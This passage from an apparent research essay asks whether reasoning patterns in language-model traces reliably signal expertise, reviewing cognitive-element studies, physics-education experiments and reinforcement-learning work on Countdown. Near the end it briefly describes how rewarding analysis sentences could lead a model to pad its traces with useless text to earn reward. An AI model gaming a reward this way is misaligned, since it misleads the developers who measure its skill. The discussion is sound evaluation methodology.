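Agreement between several measures isn't enough either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers could look consistent by the usual measure of reliability, yet they didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. Similarly, if early analysis, naming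 a principle and checking the answer all rise together in models, the cause could be a shared writing style from training.

Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues point out that developers train models on different data and to different degrees, so a benchmark may not measure the same thing in each. Dan and colleagues' physics results may be an example, since correct answers were associated with using symbols in DeepSeek-R1 but with working through numbers step by step in the smaller model trained on its outputs.

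### People and models on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of reasoning in models and people, in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including checking, working backward and organising ideas by cause, and looked for them in about 192,000 traces from 18 models that handle text, sound or images.

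To compare the models directly with people, they wrote 30 problems that require no special knowledge. Ten were story problems like those in a textbook. Ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, such as what to do about a close friend who is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. The other ten were case analyses, which are ill-structured. They collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people recruited online, and one trace per problem from each of 15 text models.

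GPT-4.1 scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length. The table shows how much higher the average score was in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

| Element | Meaning | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | Reasoning from known facts towards the goal | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Compositionality | Building complex ideas from simpler ones | +0.63 | +0.50 |
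| Selective attention | Picking out the relevant details | +0.51 | +0.59 |
| Decomposition and integration | Splitting up the problem and combining the results | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Logical coherence | Staying consistent | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| Verification | Checking steps and conclusions | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Self-awareness | Judging one's own knowledge and ability | −0.06 | +0.33 |

Twelve elements, including the first four in the table, were significantly more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones for both people and models. Across all 28 elements, the differences in people correlated with those in models at r = 0.62. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that these elements may reflect what any solver must do to solve the problems. That is plausible, since no solver can reliably answer questions about a braking car without taking account of when the car stops.

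The agreement is much weaker for each element's share of the trace (r = 0.29), and with only 28 elements, a correlation that small could easily be chance. The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because an element that hardly ever appears, such as reasoning about space, can't differ much between right and wrong answers in either group. The lower figure is more relevant to a measure like the early-analysis score, which is a share of the trace.

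Some elements clearly don't mean the same in people and models. People tend to become less coherent when they are failing, whereas models keep writing consistent text. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, compared with 1.94 and about 1.77 in models. A coherence score of 1.8 is therefore typical of a person who is right and of a model that is wrong.

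People and models also differ in when they comment on their own ability. People devoted more of the transcript to such comments when they got a problem wrong, sometimes saying that they weren't good at this type of problem. Models made such comments more often in correct traces.

### What the comparison leaves open

The participants weren't experts, and the study didn't compare them with experts. It shows which elements correlate with success, which isn't quite the same as which ones indicate expertise.

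The scoring also complicates the comparison. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference and counted it as correct if it was at least as good. For questions without a checkable answer, the reference was a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this standard, people were right 38% of the time, and the paper's averages imply about 80% for models. GPT-4.1 also labelled the elements, so any bias it has toward full, orderly reasoning would make the elements look more closely related to success than they are.

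The 450 traces came from models of very different strength, so general ability could explain part of the pattern in models, as it could in OncoRounds.

The type of problem also matters, more for models than for people. The average score for checking fell by 0.76 in models from the story problems to the case analyses, but by only 0.16 in people. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learn to check from training on problems with verifiable answers, so they check less when they can't recompute the answer. A signature that works on textbook exercises may therefore be useless on ill-structured problems.

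The researchers also studied the order of the elements, which comes closer to measuring early analysis. In the large collection, models most often began with forward chaining, doing so in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems, such as solving an equation, and in 45% on diagnosis problems. The sequences most closely associated with success on these problems began with selective attention instead, which fits the idea that good solvers work out what matters before they start deriving an answer.

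But these sequences are composites that the researchers built by choosing the opening element most associated with success, then repeatedly adding the next step with the strongest association, so there may be no single trace that follows a whole sequence. Also, on the 30 shared problems, the successful sequence for story problems began with forward chaining in both groups. Story problems most resemble ordinary textbook exercises, and even experts often have little need to write analysis for those.

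### Telling models how to reason

To test whether the successful sequences actually help, Li, Kargupta and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn them into instructions for each type of problem. For a dilemma, the instructions tell the model to identify the conflicting values, generate ways to resolve the conflict, and follow each one through. They tried the instructions on 15 open models, giving each model 50 problems of each type. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

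| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five least accurate | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The instructions helped the strongest models most, while the weakest lost accuracy overall, so producing the right pattern on request is evidently not enough if a model can't carry it out. Following a long plan is itself demanding, and the distraction may hurt a weak model more than the plan helps it.

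The 9.7-point gain depends heavily on dilemmas, where accuracy rose by 18.8 points. On the other two types of ill-structured problem, case analysis and design, the average gain was 5.2 points, slightly less than on well-structured problems.

The gain on dilemmas is also the hardest to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for questions without a checkable answer, so the instructions may have helped partly by making models' answers more like Claude's. The smaller gain on well-structured problems is better evidence because most of those problems have a definite answer.

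The researchers compared the instructions with no instructions at all. To find out whether the particular sequence matters, they would need to try equally long instructions that put the same elements in a different order or give general advice.

### Making students analyse first

Researchers have tried similar experiments on people. Mestre and colleagues divided 42 students into three groups of 14. All three groups solved the same 25 mechanics problems over five one-hour sessions.

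One group used the program that led them through an analysis. In one problem, a block slides from rest down a frictionless track, and the student has to find its speed on the flat section. The program first asks which principle applies. A student who chooses work and energy then says whether energy is conserved and which kinds of energy the block has at the start and end. The program supplies equations that match these choices, and the student solves them. If the choices are wrong, the equations are wrong too, but the program gives no warning.

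Another group used a database of 178 equations, which they could search by problem type, variable name or physics term. The database was close to a plug-and-chug aid. The third group worked with their textbook.

Before and after the sessions, students judged which of two problems would be solved more like a third, and took a problem-solving test.

| Group | Similarity judgements correct | Problem-solving score |
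|---|---|---|
| Guided analysis | 56% → 66% | 29% → 41% |
| Equation database | 61% → 61% | 36% → 45% |
| Textbook | 62% → 58% | 32% → 44% |

Only the guided group got better at judging similarity, and its judgements were still far from perfect on a test where guessing would score 50%. All three groups improved at solving problems, none significantly more than the others. Mestre and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of feedback, which left students unable to tell whether they were analysing problems properly.

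Later work was more encouraging. In *Constraining novices to perform expert-like problem analyses* (Dufresne et al., 1992), novices also had to answer questions about principles, concepts and procedures before solving problems. Their similarity judgements became more expert-like because they paid more attention to the underlying principles. A third experiment indicated that such analyses can improve problem solving too. *Promoting skilled problem-solving behavior among beginning physics students* (Mestre, Dufresne et al., 1993) reports that 42 students also came to rely more on principles when explaining physical situations in words. The number of students and the sessions match those of the 1988 study, so these were probably the same students and the result may not be independent evidence.

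Analysing first can therefore help people, but a sign of expertise can also improve faster than the expertise itself. After the 1988 sessions, a tester who saw only the similarity judgements might have concluded that the guided group's problem solving had improved the most. Mestre and colleagues favour another explanation, that similarity judgements detect small gains in expertise that a problem-solving test misses, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

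### Training a pattern into a model

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Both models played the game poorly at first. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and a program rewards successful attempts. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

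Even before this training, Qwen checked its results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these behaviours explained Qwen's progress by first training Llama on example solutions that showed them, then repeating the reinforcement learning.

| Examples that Llama saw first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
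|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four behaviours | At least as good as Qwen |
| Only wrong solutions showing all four behaviours | The same as with correct solutions |

The filler result shows that extra length alone didn't help. Llama benefited from the pattern of checking and backtracking even when the solutions were wrong. This habit gives a model more chances to reach the right answer during reinforcement learning, and the reward then strengthens whatever worked.

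The experiment shows that the behaviours cause better *learning*, but that doesn't make them a good sign of skill. After training on wrong solutions but before any reinforcement learning, Llama probably checked and backtracked often while still being poor at the game, so a tester who counted these behaviours would have overrated it.

The visible signs of checking can also fade as a model improves. Early in its training, Qwen wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. It was still checking its attempts in a sense, but a tester looking for sentences about checking would have missed this.

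When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced subgoals and working backward. Countdown is a search puzzle, so this may not apply to physics problems, where the useful behaviours could be quite different. For example, Gandhi and colleagues count working backward among the habits of expert solvers, but on easy mechanics problems it was the novices who worked backward.

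### Whether a pattern helps or only decorates

To find out whether a pattern causes better solving, a tester can prompt the model to produce it and compare the model's answers with those it gives after writing other text of the same length. For the braking car, the tester could ask the model in one run to describe what the car does from start to finish, and in another to explain what constant acceleration means. The table shows the results to expect on the 10-second question, which the rote method gets wrong.

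| Instruction | If describing the situation helps | If any relevant text helps | If the text is decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what the car does | More right answers | More right answers | No change |
| Explain constant acceleration | No change | More right answers | No change |

A fair test would use the same general instruction on many problems, because in a single problem, asking about the whole motion could hint that the car stops. It would also need a model that often fails these problems, so that there is room to improve.

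A pattern can be a good sign of expertise without causing it. If well-organised knowledge makes people better at both sorting and solving problems, their sorting reveals their skill even if practising sorting doesn't improve their solving. A pattern can also help with solving without being a useful sign of expertise. Planning might help every model, but if they all plan, seeing a plan doesn't distinguish one solution from another.

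Training can destroy a sign of the first sort. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest rewarding models for using particular elements, or elements they rarely use, to keep their reasoning varied. They also warn that researchers risk optimising what they measure instead of what matters, and this proposal could lead to that. If a developer rewards sentences of analysis, a model may earn the reward most easily by adding true but useless ones, as in the padded braking-car trace. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this incentive, but it doesn't remove harmless decorative text, and Qwen's fading remarks show that it can also hide useful work. A likelihood ratio measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

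A tester can use a signature without knowing how a model organises its knowledge, though, as long as the signature predicts whether the model will also succeed on altered versions of the problem. Research on human experts is then useful only for suggesting signatures to try, and the third premise of the analogy is unnecessary. Such tests are also easier to run on models than on people, because a tester can give the same model many versions of a problem in separate sessions without it remembering the earlier ones.

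The test should be one that a bad signature would fail. Sühr and colleagues recall the early use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network. The maps looked convincing until researchers found that networks with random weights produced similar ones. A tester could run a comparable check on process signatures by using Gandhi and colleagues' method to train a weak model on wrong solutions full of careful-looking analysis, then scoring its traces alongside those of a model that solves the altered problems. If both get high scores, the signature is measuring writing style.
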